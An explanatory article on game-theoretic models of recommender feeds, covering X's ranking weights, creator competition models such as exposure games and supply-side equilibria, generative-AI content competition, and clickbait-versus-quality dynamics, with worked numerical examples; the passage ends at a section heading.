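# Recommender systems as games: how feed ranking shapes the behaviour of users and creators, and its social effects

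## How a ranked feed can be described as a game

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses which items each user of an online service sees. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, to suggest products. Social media companies followed in the 2010s with the ranked feed, which orders posts by predicted response instead of putting the newest first, as a chronological feed does. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the change in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Early feeds contained posts from the accounts a user had subscribed to. Reshare buttons then let posts travel through networks of acquaintances. More recently, platforms have begun to pick posts by predicted response and to rely less and less on who follows whom, most clearly in TikTok's main feed.

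Ranking affects what people post as well as what they see. Someone who makes videos for a living notices which ones attract viewers and makes more of that kind. Viewers click, skip or leave, and the platform adjusts its algorithm in response. The best choice for each of them depends on what the others do, and game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its main use here is to work out the outcome at which everyone stops adjusting, which may be one that nobody would have chosen.

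### From candidates to a sorted feed

Most large platforms build a feed in roughly the same way. X, formerly Twitter, is the best example because it has published much of its code.

The process begins with a quick search for candidates, because no computer can score billions of posts in the moment before a page loads. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that this step collects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's past interests. Filters discard duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

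A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, based mainly on how the user and people with similar histories behaved before. The notes to X's May 2026 code list fifteen predicted responses (X, 2026). Most are welcome, such as liking, replying to, reposting, sharing or lingering over a post. Four are unwelcome: marking a post "not interested", blocking its author, muting its author, and reporting the post.

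The third step turns these predictions into one number. If *p* stands for the probability of a response and *w* for the weight that the platform gives it, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

with negative weights for the unwelcome responses. Finally the system sorts the candidates by score. A few adjustments come on top: X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, for instance, and slots advertisements in between.

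Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful distinction between two steps in this procedure. Predicting responses is forecasting, which can be right or wrong, while setting the weights is a judgement by the platform about what each response is worth. In the code that X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of drawing a reply from a given user, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. Its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A second post, with chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30%, scores about 0.25 and ranks below the first. If the reply weight falls to 5.0, as in the weights X published in August 2026, and the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.16 and about 0.21. The second post now ranks higher, although neither the posts nor the user's inclinations have changed.

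Outsiders could not always see these numbers. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights in the 2025 release, all set to a placeholder of zero. The August 2026 release filled in working values. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that one of them, the weight for copying a post's link, is forty times the weight for a like. Other platforms use different measures (YouTube ranks by expected watch time), but the measure is nearly always some form of engagement, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

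### Who is playing

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and what each gets from every combination of choices. What each player knows also matters.

The platform chooses the candidate sources, the weights and the filters. It wants advertising revenue, users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. As Narayanan explains in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, these goals are little help in deciding which post to show one person at one moment, so the platform uses engagement as a proxy. It knows far more than anyone else about what people do on the platform, but less about what they would want on reflection or what creators could make if they tried.

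Creators, who make content that the recommender may show, choose topics, styles and how often to post, and they can quit. Many want exposure, which is the share of user attention that the recommender gives them, and the income that comes with it. They make these choices with poor information. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, describe a creator whose work fails to find an audience. There may be no demand for that kind of content, the work may be bad, or too many others may offer the same thing. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the creator usually cannot tell which is true, although the platform often could.

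Users decide what to watch, what to click and whether to return. They want to enjoy themselves, learn things or keep up with friends. They know their own tastes better than the platform does, but not perfectly, since they partly discover what they like by using the feed. Some, called strategic users, also click or avoid clicking to influence what the recommender shows them later.

Advertisers choose which audiences to pay for and what to show them. They want sales, and they learn from clicks and purchases. Boutilier and colleagues count advertisers among the actors in the system, but their examples include only users and creators. This common simplification leaves advertisers represented only by the platform's interest in attention.

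### Two creators and a hundred viewers

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) opens with a population of many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. A simple version with invented numbers has 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and two creators, A and B, who each make one kind of content. The feed shows fans only their own topic, splits them evenly among the creators who cover it, and loses those whose topic nobody covers. Creators care only about how many viewers they get. The table gives A's viewers first, then B's.

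| | B makes sports | B makes travel |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes sports** | 40, 40 | 80, 20 |
| **A makes travel** | 20, 80 | 10, 10 |

If B makes sports, A gets 40 viewers from sports and 20 from travel. If B makes travel, A gets 80 from sports and 10 from travel. Sports is better either way, and the same holds for B, so both make sports. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The travel fans leave because neither creator makes travel content.

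The price of anarchy measures the welfare lost at equilibrium. It divides the best achievable total welfare by the total welfare of the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means no loss. Counting one unit of welfare for every fan who finds their topic, the best arrangement scores 100 and the equilibrium scores 80, which gives a price of anarchy of 100/80 = 1.25. Because the measure uses totals, it can look mild even though travel fans find nothing on their topic.

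More creators change the result. If five creators all make sports posts, each gets 16 viewers, and any one of them would do better by switching to travel, which has 20 fans. Once one has switched, all five have exactly 20 viewers, nobody gains by switching again, and every fan finds their topic. With only four creators, each would get 20 viewers (80/4) in sports and the same number by moving alone to travel, so none would gain by leaving. The feed ranks posts exactly as it did before, but crowding in sports has made travel the better choice for one creator.

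Each of the five creators would be content to let another move to travel, so without a way to decide who moves, all five may stay put or two may move at once. Game theorists describe this with a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The five-creator game has an equilibrium in which every creator makes travel content with a probability of about 7% and expects about 17 viewers from either topic. All five then choose sports about 68% of the time, and the feed serves 86 fans on average. This gives a price of anarchy of about 1.16, whereas the equilibrium in which exactly one creator makes travel content has no such loss. The price of anarchy therefore depends on which equilibria one counts.

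To check that they are in a Nash equilibrium, creators would have to know what every alternative would have earned them, but real creators see only how their own posts did. Yao and colleagues therefore use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A long record of what all the creators posted each week fits the definition if no creator would have done better on average by always making one fixed kind of content while everyone else's posts stayed the same. Suppose the five creators take weekly turns at travel while the others cover sports, so that each gets 20 viewers every week. A creator who always covered sports would have averaged 19.2 viewers, because in one week out of five nobody would have covered travel and all five would have shared the sports fans. A creator who always covered travel would have averaged 12. Taking turns is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

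Coarse correlated equilibrium is a useful concept here because creators can reach it by trial and error. If each creator learns well enough that its average regret at not having stuck to the best fixed alternative shrinks to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, even if behaviour never settles down. In Yao and colleagues' model, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, because a small change in one creator's content can push another off a user's list entirely. They still show that the price of anarchy is below 2 when creators earn in proportion to how much viewers enjoy their work. This bound does not hold when creators compete for exposure alone.

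So far the creators have responded to a fixed rule, but the platform chooses that rule. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first and the other responds. The leader benefits from foreseeing that response. In the two-creator example, a platform that pays creators per view could announce that travel views earn 2.1 times as much as sports views. Travel is then worth 42 to a creator who has it alone, compared with 40 for half the sports audience, so one creator moves to travel.

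Boutilier and colleagues give an example with the same structure, without using Stackelberg's name. Two creators serve eight users. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator with fewer than four users quits. If the recommender gives everyone their best match, the second creator quits after one round, and three users are left with the first creator, whose content suits them badly. A recommender that anticipates this sends the second creator one of the first creator's five users, chosen because they like both creators almost equally. The second creator then stays, so the other three users keep content they value a great deal, while the user who was moved is only slightly worse off.

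Real platforms commit to a ranking rule less firmly than the leader in the textbook game. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, lists five successive values of the penalty for a predicted "not interested" between August and December 2026, rising from 43.2 to 55.72 points (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). A creator who adapts their posts to one month's rule may face a different rule the next month.

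### Where unintended outcomes come from

The travel fans could lose their content for reasons unrelated to competition between creators. If advertisers will pay for sports fans but not for travel fans, the platform may see no loss in letting the travel fans go. Better prediction will not help, because the platform's goal differs from user welfare, meaning how well off users are by their own considered judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a real case in which the two diverged. Around the start of 2021, Facebook used user surveys to train a model that recognised posts people considered "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

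Or suppose the platform sincerely wants to please a hundred travel fans but misreads them. They click on sports clips because they have nothing better to look at, or stop to argue in the comments, and the platform wrongly takes this logged activity as a signal that they are all keen sports fans. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) finds a similar fault in X's feed, which wrongly treats outrage as interest.

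Neither problem occurs in the original example. The platform wants to serve all hundred fans, knows exactly what each of them likes, and sorts without error. Twenty fans still end up with nothing because the creators adapted to the rule. Better surveys would not help them, because the platform already knows their tastes.

Real feeds usually mix these causes. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Clicks were already a poor measure of interest, and they got worse as creators learned which thumbnails drew them. Creators can adapt quickly. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and by 17 August the trade press was carrying advice on how to post based on them, such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). The platform adapts in turn. By Mick's reading, X now labels posts that fish for replies and has built a rule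 that gives them no points for predicted replies, though he could not confirm from the public code that the last switch needed to activate the rule was on.

### A fixed point and a single recommendation

If the two creators described earlier start on different topics, every fan gets the right content, and checking the hundred recommendations one at a time would reveal no mistakes. But the travel creator has 20 viewers and could get 40 in sports, so they switch. Travel fans then have no recommendations, while sports fans still get the best available. The harm comes from the switch, so judging each recommendation separately will miss it.

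*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) offers a general framework that treats the recommender and each person who uses it, viewer or creator, as a dynamical system. Each system has an internal state (a viewer's tastes, a creator's plans, the recommender's estimates) that changes with every input and produces an output. The systems are coupled because the recommender's output is the viewer's input, and the viewer's behaviour becomes the recommender's next input. Each state follows *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ), where *u* is the input and *w* covers outside disturbances, and a second function turns the state into observable behaviour. The definition requires the recommender's output to change the user's state, so it excludes models with fixed tastes and a fixed stock of content, and therefore many standard ways of designing recommenders.

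Their simplest example concerns boredom. A viewer's attention span halves at every step and then grows by the quality of the video just shown, and watch time equals attention multiplied by quality. If quality stays at 1, attention settles at a fixed point of 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again, and watch time is also 2. If quality then drops permanently to 0.5, watch time falls to 1 on the next video. Attention then starts to shrink too, so watch time keeps falling, to 0.75, then 0.625, and eventually to 0.5. A policy of poor recommendations therefore cuts watch time by three quarters, but anyone who measured only the effect of the first poor recommendation would see a fall of half. When several players adapt to one another, the first effect can even be the opposite of the long-term one. Facebook, for example, found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered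 it over a year.

A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of this sort for players who respond to one another, and an equilibrium effect is a change that appears only once everyone has adapted to a new ranking rule. Platforms' ordinary A/B tests, which give a new rule to a random group of users and compare them with the rest, are not designed to detect equilibrium effects. TikTok tested a new source of candidates this way, and the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives a gain of about 4.1% in engagement with the category of content the source was built for and 0.01% in engagement overall. These are sound measures of how users respond to the new source with the creators as they are. But if creators eventually changed what they make because of the new source, the comparison would not show it, because both groups draw on the same pool of creators and would both see the change.

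Dean and colleagues see four uses for models of the whole loop: building more realistic simulators, monitoring live systems, predicting the effects of a rule before anyone adopts it, and choosing interventions. Most of the work they surveyed on content recommendation was about the last two. They also found that researchers had largely modelled viewers and creators separately, and had mostly used game theory to model creators.

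## Models of creators competing for exposure

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling published a model of two sellers choosing where to stand on a street. In its simplest version, both charge the same price, customers live evenly along the street, and everyone buys from the nearer seller. If the sellers stand a quarter of the way in from opposite ends, each gets half the customers, and the average customer walks an eighth of the street's length. But either seller can gain customers by moving toward the other, because the customers behind the one who moves are still closer to that seller. The two end up side by side in the middle, where each still has half the customers but the average walk has doubled to a quarter of the street's length.

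The street can also stand for a range of content, with users preferring content closest to their own taste. Two creators competing for exposure will then make nearly the same thing, but this result requires exactly two creators. Three never settle, because the outer two close in on the one in the middle, who then jumps to the outside, and the process repeats. Four can settle in two pairs, one pair a quarter of the way in from each end. Much of the later work on creators is about when they crowd together, when they spread out, and when they keep moving.

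### A recommender that sometimes shows nothing

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) looked for a recommender under which creators always settle on which items to make. In their model, each creator picks one item from a finite list and earns one unit whenever the recommender shows it to a user. Each user has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for every item. Their example has three users and two creators, A, who can make either of two items, and B, who can make only one.

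| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's first item** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **A's second item** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **B's item** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the recommender shows each user the available item they like most. A's first item would be shown to users 2 and 3, and the second only to user 3, so A makes the first. Total satisfaction is then 2.0, compared with 2.6 if A had made the second.

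In other games of this kind the creators never settle at all. The satisfaction levels can form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, in which each item beats one rival for two users out of three and loses to another by the same margin. Whoever is losing then switches. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that no recommender can avoid this if it always shows something and is also fair to creators. Fairness here means that:

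- an item with zero satisfaction for a user never reaches that user;
- items a user likes equally have equal chances;
- a user's favourite has a better chance than the rest;
- adding or removing other users changes nothing.

Their solution is a recommender that sometimes shows nothing. They call it the Shapley mediator, after Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member contributes. For each user, the recommender draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks at random among the items whose satisfaction level is at least that high. If no item qualifies, the user sees nothing. In the example, A can now expect 1.6 displays from the second item and 0.7 from the first, so A makes the second. Total satisfaction rises to 2.145, even though each user has a 10% or 20% chance of seeing nothing.

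Under this rule, creators always eventually stop switching items because the game has a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a creator's payoff whenever that creator alone switches. Each profitable switch therefore raises the potential. It cannot rise forever because there are finitely many combinations of items, so creators who keep making profitable switches eventually run out of them. They are then in a pure Nash equilibrium, where everyone makes a definite choice instead of randomizing.

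The guarantee covers stability but not welfare. The loss to creators is limited, since with *N* of them the price of anarchy, measured in total displays, is at most 2 − 1/*N*. The loss to users has no such bound. Suppose a lone creator can make either an item that one user likes at level 1 or an item that each of 100 users likes at level 0.011. The niche item gets one display and the bland one an expected 1.1, so the creator makes the bland one. Total satisfaction is then about 0.012 (100 × 0.011 × 0.011) instead of 1, and with more users the loss can be arbitrarily large. Users' loss is also unbounded if the system always shows each user their favourite. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz do find a bound, a factor of 4, if users are happiest when they see nothing. That assumption is reasonable for advertisements in an app but odd for a feed.

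### How exploration changes what creators make

Real recommenders do not work with a short list of items. Many represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from past behaviour, and score an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and an item at (0.8, 0.6) have a score of 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. Hron, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, built what they call an exposure game on this kind of scoring. Each of *n* creators chooses a vector *s*ᵢ of length 1, and a user with vector *c* sees creator *i*'s item with probability

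*p*ᵢ = exp(*c*·*s*ᵢ/τ) ÷ [exp(*c*·*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*c*·*s*ₙ/τ)]

This formula is the softmax, and τ is its temperature. A creator's payoff is their share of attention, which is the average of *p*ᵢ over all users. If two items score 0.8 and 0.6 with a user, the higher-scored one appears 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 55% at 1 and 50.5% at 10. At a temperature of zero, the user always sees the top-scored item. A high temperature can represent exploration, as well as users who scroll past the first post or arrive through outside links.

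With two creators, two-number vectors, no negative entries and zero temperature, the game is equivalent to Hotelling's street, and a pure equilibrium always exists. Without those restrictions, there may not be one. For example, suppose three users are spaced evenly around a circle, two creators also choose points on it, and each user sees the nearer creator. Wherever one creator stands, the other can find a point closer to two of the three users. Each can therefore always get two thirds of the attention by moving, but they cannot both have two thirds, so one of them always has a reason to move. A little randomness in the ranking does not change this. Hron and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists, which might describe creators who divide their time among several kinds of content.

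At high temperatures the outcome is quite different. Exposure is then close to an equal share for everyone, plus a small correction:

*p*ᵢ ≈ 1/*n* + (creator *i*'s score − the average score) ÷ (*n*τ)

The correction is proportional to the score, so its sum over all users depends only on how well the item matches the *average* user vector. A creator can therefore gain as much from an item that a few people love as from one that many people mildly like. If 80% of users care only about sports and 20% only about travel, the average user is at (0.8, 0.2), and every creator does best with the same blend of four parts sports to one part travel. Hron and colleagues proved that, if the average user vector is not zero and the temperature is high enough, no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by moving away from the blend that best matches the average user when all the others choose it.

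Heavy exploration can weaken a niche creator's position, even though it gives unknown items a chance. A travel specialist has an advantage because travel fans see their videos more often than other creators' videos. Heavy exploration takes much of that advantage away by showing the specialist's videos to sports fans and sports videos to travel fans. With little exploration, a niche is worth defending, and creators in the model either settle near clusters of users, slightly toward the users a rival could most easily win, or never settle. Hron and colleagues saw the same crowding at high temperatures when they computed approximate equilibria from real film and music ratings.

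Platforms have good reason to explore, because a recommender that never tries anything new cannot learn what people like. The usual analysis weighs a few poor recommendations now against better ones later. The theorem shows that exploration also changes what creators make, which that analysis leaves out, but it does not imply that platforms should stop exploring.

### The cost of pleasing everyone

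Creators in the exposure game can make any item of length 1 at no cost. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), they also choose the length, and longer items cost more to make. The direction of an item's vector represents its genre, and the length represents its quality. Each user sees the item that scores highest for them, and its creator earns one unit. Making an item *p* costs ‖*p*‖^β, the length raised to the power β, so doubling quality doubles the cost if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 2.

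Whether creators specialize depends on β, and the simplest case shows why. Take two users with nothing in common, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An item at (*q*, 0) is worth *q* to the first user and nothing to the second, and it costs *q*^β. To be worth *q* to both users an item must be at (*q*, *q*). Its length is √(*q*² + *q*²) = √2 × *q*, so it costs

(√2 × *q*)^β = 2^(β/2) × *q*^β

Pleasing both users therefore costs 2^(β/2) times as much as pleasing one and earns twice as much. The two factors are equal at β = 2. At β = 1, pleasing both costs only 1.41 times as much, so a creator should try to please both. At β = 4, it costs four times as much for twice the income, so specializing is better. This comparison ignores what rivals do, but the full analysis gives the same threshold. An equilibrium in which all creators make the same genre exists if and only if β is at most 2.

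The threshold rises as tastes become more similar. For two equal groups of users whose vectors are at an angle θ, it is 2/(1 − cos θ), so at 60 degrees creators specialize only if β exceeds 4. The number of creators doesn't affect specialization, but the way costs combine does. If an item's cost depends only on its strongest feature, a film that is both a good drama and a good comedy costs no more than one that is just a good drama, and there is always an equilibrium with a single genre.

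This game has no pure equilibrium at any β. When two creators tie for a user, either can win outright by making a slightly better item, and when there is no tie, a winner can save money by making a slightly worse one. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore study mixed strategies in which all creators randomize in the same way, and they count the genres that could turn up. For two equal groups of users, there is either one genre or infinitely many. Above the threshold, creators spread themselves over a continuous range of blends instead of picking one group to serve, because none of them knows which blends the others will make. The number of genres falls to two only in the limit of infinitely many creators.

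Specialization also changes what creators earn. If everyone makes the same genre, they can compete only on quality, and they raise it until the cost uses up all the income, leaving no profit. If they specialize, they often avoid competing directly and can make a profit. With two creators, two users with nothing in common and β of at least 2, Jagadeesan and colleagues found an equilibrium in which every item costs 2/β to produce. Each creator wins one user on average, so the profit is 1 − 2/β, which is zero when β is 2 and a half when β is 4. As the number of creators grows, the profit per creator eventually disappears, because *P* creators together cannot earn more than the income from all the users.

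Users may be worse off when creators earn this profit. A specialist makes content closer to what some users want but is under less pressure to make it well. Jagadeesan and colleagues do not settle which effect is larger. They show that when there is only one genre, it maximizes the product of all users' satisfaction, a compromise that avoids leaving any user with nothing.

### Comparing the predictions

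The two models become similar as β grows without limit, because the cost of any item shorter than 1 falls to zero and the cost of any longer item grows without limit. This is roughly the exposure game's rule that every item has length 1. The correspondence is not exact, because the exposure game sometimes has pure equilibria and the model with costs never does. In the exposure game, variety depends on the temperature the platform chooses, while in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model it depends on creators' costs and users' tastes. Together, the models suggest that always showing the best match is not enough to produce niches, because creators will still make similar items if they can please everyone at low cost.

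*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators are rewarded for engagement, so they gain more from a user who loves an item than from one who merely sees it. Each creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the features in the vectors. When an item matches a user better, the recommender shows it more often and the user engages with it more when it appears. Concentrating effort therefore brings increasing returns, and under mild conditions every creator in equilibrium puts all their effort into one feature. At high temperatures they all choose the most popular feature, whereas the creators in Hron and colleagues' model would make an average blend. At low temperatures they spread out across features.

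Acharya and colleagues also solve a simple case in which each user cares about one feature and the chance that a user sees an item is proportional to how well it matches the user. Creators then divide among the features roughly in proportion to how many fans each has. With 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and five creators, four make sports and one makes travel, as in the five-creator example in the previous section.

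| Model | What creators choose | What makes content more alike | What makes it more varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling | A point on a line | Having only two sellers | Having four or more |
| Hron and colleagues | A direction | High temperature | Low temperature, if creators settle |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | A direction and a quality | Low β, similar tastes | High β, different tastes |
| Acharya and colleagues | A division of effort | High temperature | Low temperature |

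Acharya and colleagues found that lower temperatures raised the average payoff of both creators and users, and they recommend low temperatures partly for this reason. But in their model the two totals are equal by definition because both add up engagement, so creators and users necessarily benefit together. The recommender also knows everyone's tastes from the start, so exploration has drawbacks but no benefits in the model.

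### Whether creators ever settle

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if creators can reach it. Acharya and colleagues tested whether they can by letting simulated creators take turns switching to their best option in 360 games based on film ratings. Under the softmax rule, creators stopped switching in all 360 games at temperatures of 0.1 and above, and in 342 at 0.01. When the recommender always showed the best match, they stopped in only 269. Creators were therefore most likely to keep switching under the rules that gave users the best matches.

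More recent work studies creators who make any change that helps, even if it is not the best one. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) applies this to web publishers who want AI search engines to cite them. Each publisher starts with a document and can revise it, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the original. The AI system's answer blends the documents it retrieves with its prior knowledge, and publishers gain when their documents are close to that answer. The target therefore moves whenever a publisher revises a document that feeds into the answer, unlike in ordinary search, where pages compete to match a fixed query.

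Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers under three rules for assigning citations. When the closest document received all the credit, the publishers almost never settled. Under a softmax rule, they settled every time when the answer drew on all five documents, though the study also includes constructed cases in which they would not. The third rule, under which credit falls linearly with distance, is the only one proven to make publishers settle. The proof requires the system to use every document, so it does not cover most systems, which retrieve only the best few. Diversifying the results may help publishers settle. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) reports simulations of ordinary search under two ranking rules that deliberately cover different aspects of a query, and publishers settled in every run.

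Users were often better off without stability in Dekel and colleagues' simulations, although Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz treat it as a basic requirement for a recommender. In most of the simulations, the winner-takes-all rule gave users the most relevant answers and citations, even though publishers never stopped revising their documents. The burden fell on the publishers, who made large changes to win credit that they soon lost again.

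All these simulated creators know exactly what a change will earn them. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) drops that assumption in a small model where creators try random variations on their content and keep those that seem to do better. The rewards they see are noisy, partly because the platform is unsure who will like a new item. More noise slows their learning, and past a certain point they can no longer tell improvements from luck and remain stuck with mediocre content. Exploration can reduce the platform's uncertainty and so help creators learn, a benefit that the exposure game leaves out.

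### Competing with free content

Generative AI changes the cost side of these models, since a creator can now post something without making it. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, considers a platform where consumers and creators have the same spread of tastes. A creator can make an item to their own taste at a cost *c*, or take a random item from an AI model for nothing. Consumers cannot tell the difference. An item of a given type earns its creator

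(1 − γ) × (*p*/*q*)^α

where γ is the platform's cut, *p* is the density of consumers who want that type, *q* is the density of content that supplies it, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is a half, a type that is four times as much in demand as in supply earns twice the normal amount.

Before AI, if the normal earnings per item cover the cost of production, everyone makes what they like and supply matches demand exactly. Once AI is available, working by hand makes sense only if it earns at least *c* more than the average AI item. Since items of the same type earn the same, this can happen only for types in short supply, and the shortage must persist for human creators to keep working. Chaimanowong proves that the mix of content then cannot match consumers' tastes unless the AI model reproduces those tastes perfectly. Total engagement falls, even though content costs less to produce.

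A better AI model gives creators less reason to work by hand. In one example, half the consumers want one style and half want another, and producing an item costs exactly as much as it normally earns. Some creators continue to work by hand only if the AI model devotes less than about 14% of its output to the style it neglects. Above that level, all creators use AI, and the consumers who want the neglected style remain underserved.

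Chaimanowong proposes that the platform pay a bonus to any item that earns more than a set amount. The platform does not need to detect AI content, because high earnings indicate that a type of content is scarce. A well-chosen bonus brings the mix of content closer to consumers' tastes and can raise the platform's profit, though some AI content always remains. If the bonus is too large, there is no equilibrium, because creators move into a scarce type until it no longer qualifies and then leave.

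These results depend on AI items being as good as human ones and on creators having no control over what the AI makes. A creator who could prompt the AI toward scarce types would fill the gaps without effort. Chaimanowong answers that the model describes variation within a single prompt, such as pictures of a dog with a tennis ball, and that steering the output further does take effort.

Payment may not protect human creators. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) describes a platform that earns less on human creators' work than on AI-generated content, so it sells as much AI content as it can without driving away a creator it needs. Payment that makes the creator more willing to stay could therefore let the platform sell more AI content. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) assumes that an AI model's capability depends on the amount of training data. Chaimanowong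 takes the AI model as given, so his main results do not include any decline in its quality as human work becomes scarcer.

### What these models cannot show

These models can't predict how much variety a real platform will have without values for β and the temperature. β is especially hard to measure because it describes how much harder it would be for a creator to make something better than they now make. Hron and colleagues caution against treating their predictions as definitive. They assume that creators know the whole game, can place their content anywhere they like, are equally skilled, and compete for a fixed pool of attention. Many creators also choose what to make for reasons unrelated to exposure.

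These models cannot show that users are well served, even when creators' strategies reach an equilibrium. Most of them equate an item's value to the user with the recommender's score or the engagement it predicts. Creators can then win attention only by making something users want more, which leaves out tactics such as misleading thumbnails and posts written to start arguments.

Testing the predictions is difficult too. Ordinary A/B tests miss how creators adapt, and as Hron and colleagues point out, a platform cannot easily assign creators to different ranking rules unless it restricts each one's work to part of the audience. Creators also take time to respond. Observing many niches on a platform would reveal little about their cause, since low exploration, steep production costs and varied tastes all lead to niches.

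## Models of clickbait, quality and content filters

Creators can also win attention without improving their content. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) study creators who can use gaming tricks. These are features of content that raise engagement but make users worse off, such as a sensational headline or an insult that people stop to answer.

Each creator chooses a level of quality, *q*, and a level of gaming, *g*. In the simplest version of the model,

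- engagement = *q* + *g*
- user's utility = *a* + *q* − *g*/*t*
- creator's cost = *q* + *kg*

Here *a* is what a user gets from content that took no effort, *t* is the user's tolerance for gaming, and *k* is the cost of gaming relative to quality, which is always below 1. All creators choose at the same time. A user then arrives, who would leave rather than accept a utility below zero, so the platform considers only items that give this user at least zero and shows the one with the highest engagement. That item's creator earns 1, and all creators incur their costs whether or not anyone sees their work.

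### Gaming up to the point of leaving

Suppose there are two creators, gaming takes almost no effort, and all users are alike, with *a* and *t* both equal to 1. Utility is then 1 + *q* − *g*. A creator who adds neither quality nor gaming offers users a utility of 1, but a rival can beat that creator by adding a little gaming. The creators keep outdoing each other this way until gaming reaches 1 and utility falls to zero. Any more gaming would make users leave unless the creator added an equal amount of quality. Creators therefore set *g* = 1 + *q* and compete on quality, which takes effort.

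As in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, there is no pure equilibrium. Each creator picks a quality level at random, with all levels between 0 and 1 equally likely. A creator who picks 0.6 has a 60% chance of beating the rival and spends 0.6, so they break even on average, and the same is true at every other level. Users get a utility of zero whichever item they see.

If the platform instead recommends at random among the items users would accept, effort does not improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so neither creator makes any, and users get a utility of 1. If the platform could rank by quality alone, creators would have no reason to game the ranking and would again choose quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Users would see the better of the two items.

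| Ranking rule | Average quality shown | Average gaming shown | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever users are all alike, *a* is positive and gaming takes less effort than quality. If *a* is zero or negative, users get zero under both rules. The example meets all three conditions. The result does not require gaming to be effortless. If gaming takes a tenth as much effort as quality, users in the example get about 0.003 on average, because creators occasionally use less gaming than users would tolerate.

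Making gaming harder can lower the quality of what users see. If *k* rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, the average quality shown falls from 0.67 to 0.14. Creators still compete until their effort uses up the value of the prize, but more of that effort now goes into gaming. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, as X has done, so that creators don't waste effort working out what the rules reward. But users' utility also depends on how much gaming they face, and in this example easier gaming leaves them slightly worse off overall. Their average utility is 0 when *k* is 0 and about 0.08 when *k* is 0.5, because at the higher *k* creators more often stop short of the gaming users would tolerate.

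### Good content with clickbait headlines

In the example, the items with the most gaming are also the best made. More generally, when users are alike and gaming takes some effort, each item that creators make in equilibrium has at least as much quality as any other equilibrium item with less gaming. Users put up with a sensational headline only if the article is good enough to make up for it. When users differ in their tolerance for gaming, the items lie on several curves, one for each kind of user. Quality and gaming rise together along each curve, but not necessarily between items on different curves.

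Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their ranked and chronological feeds. They measured gaming by how angry the author seemed to the reader, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds, it was indistinguishable from zero. Even the larger correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others.

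### Less engagement from engagement ranking

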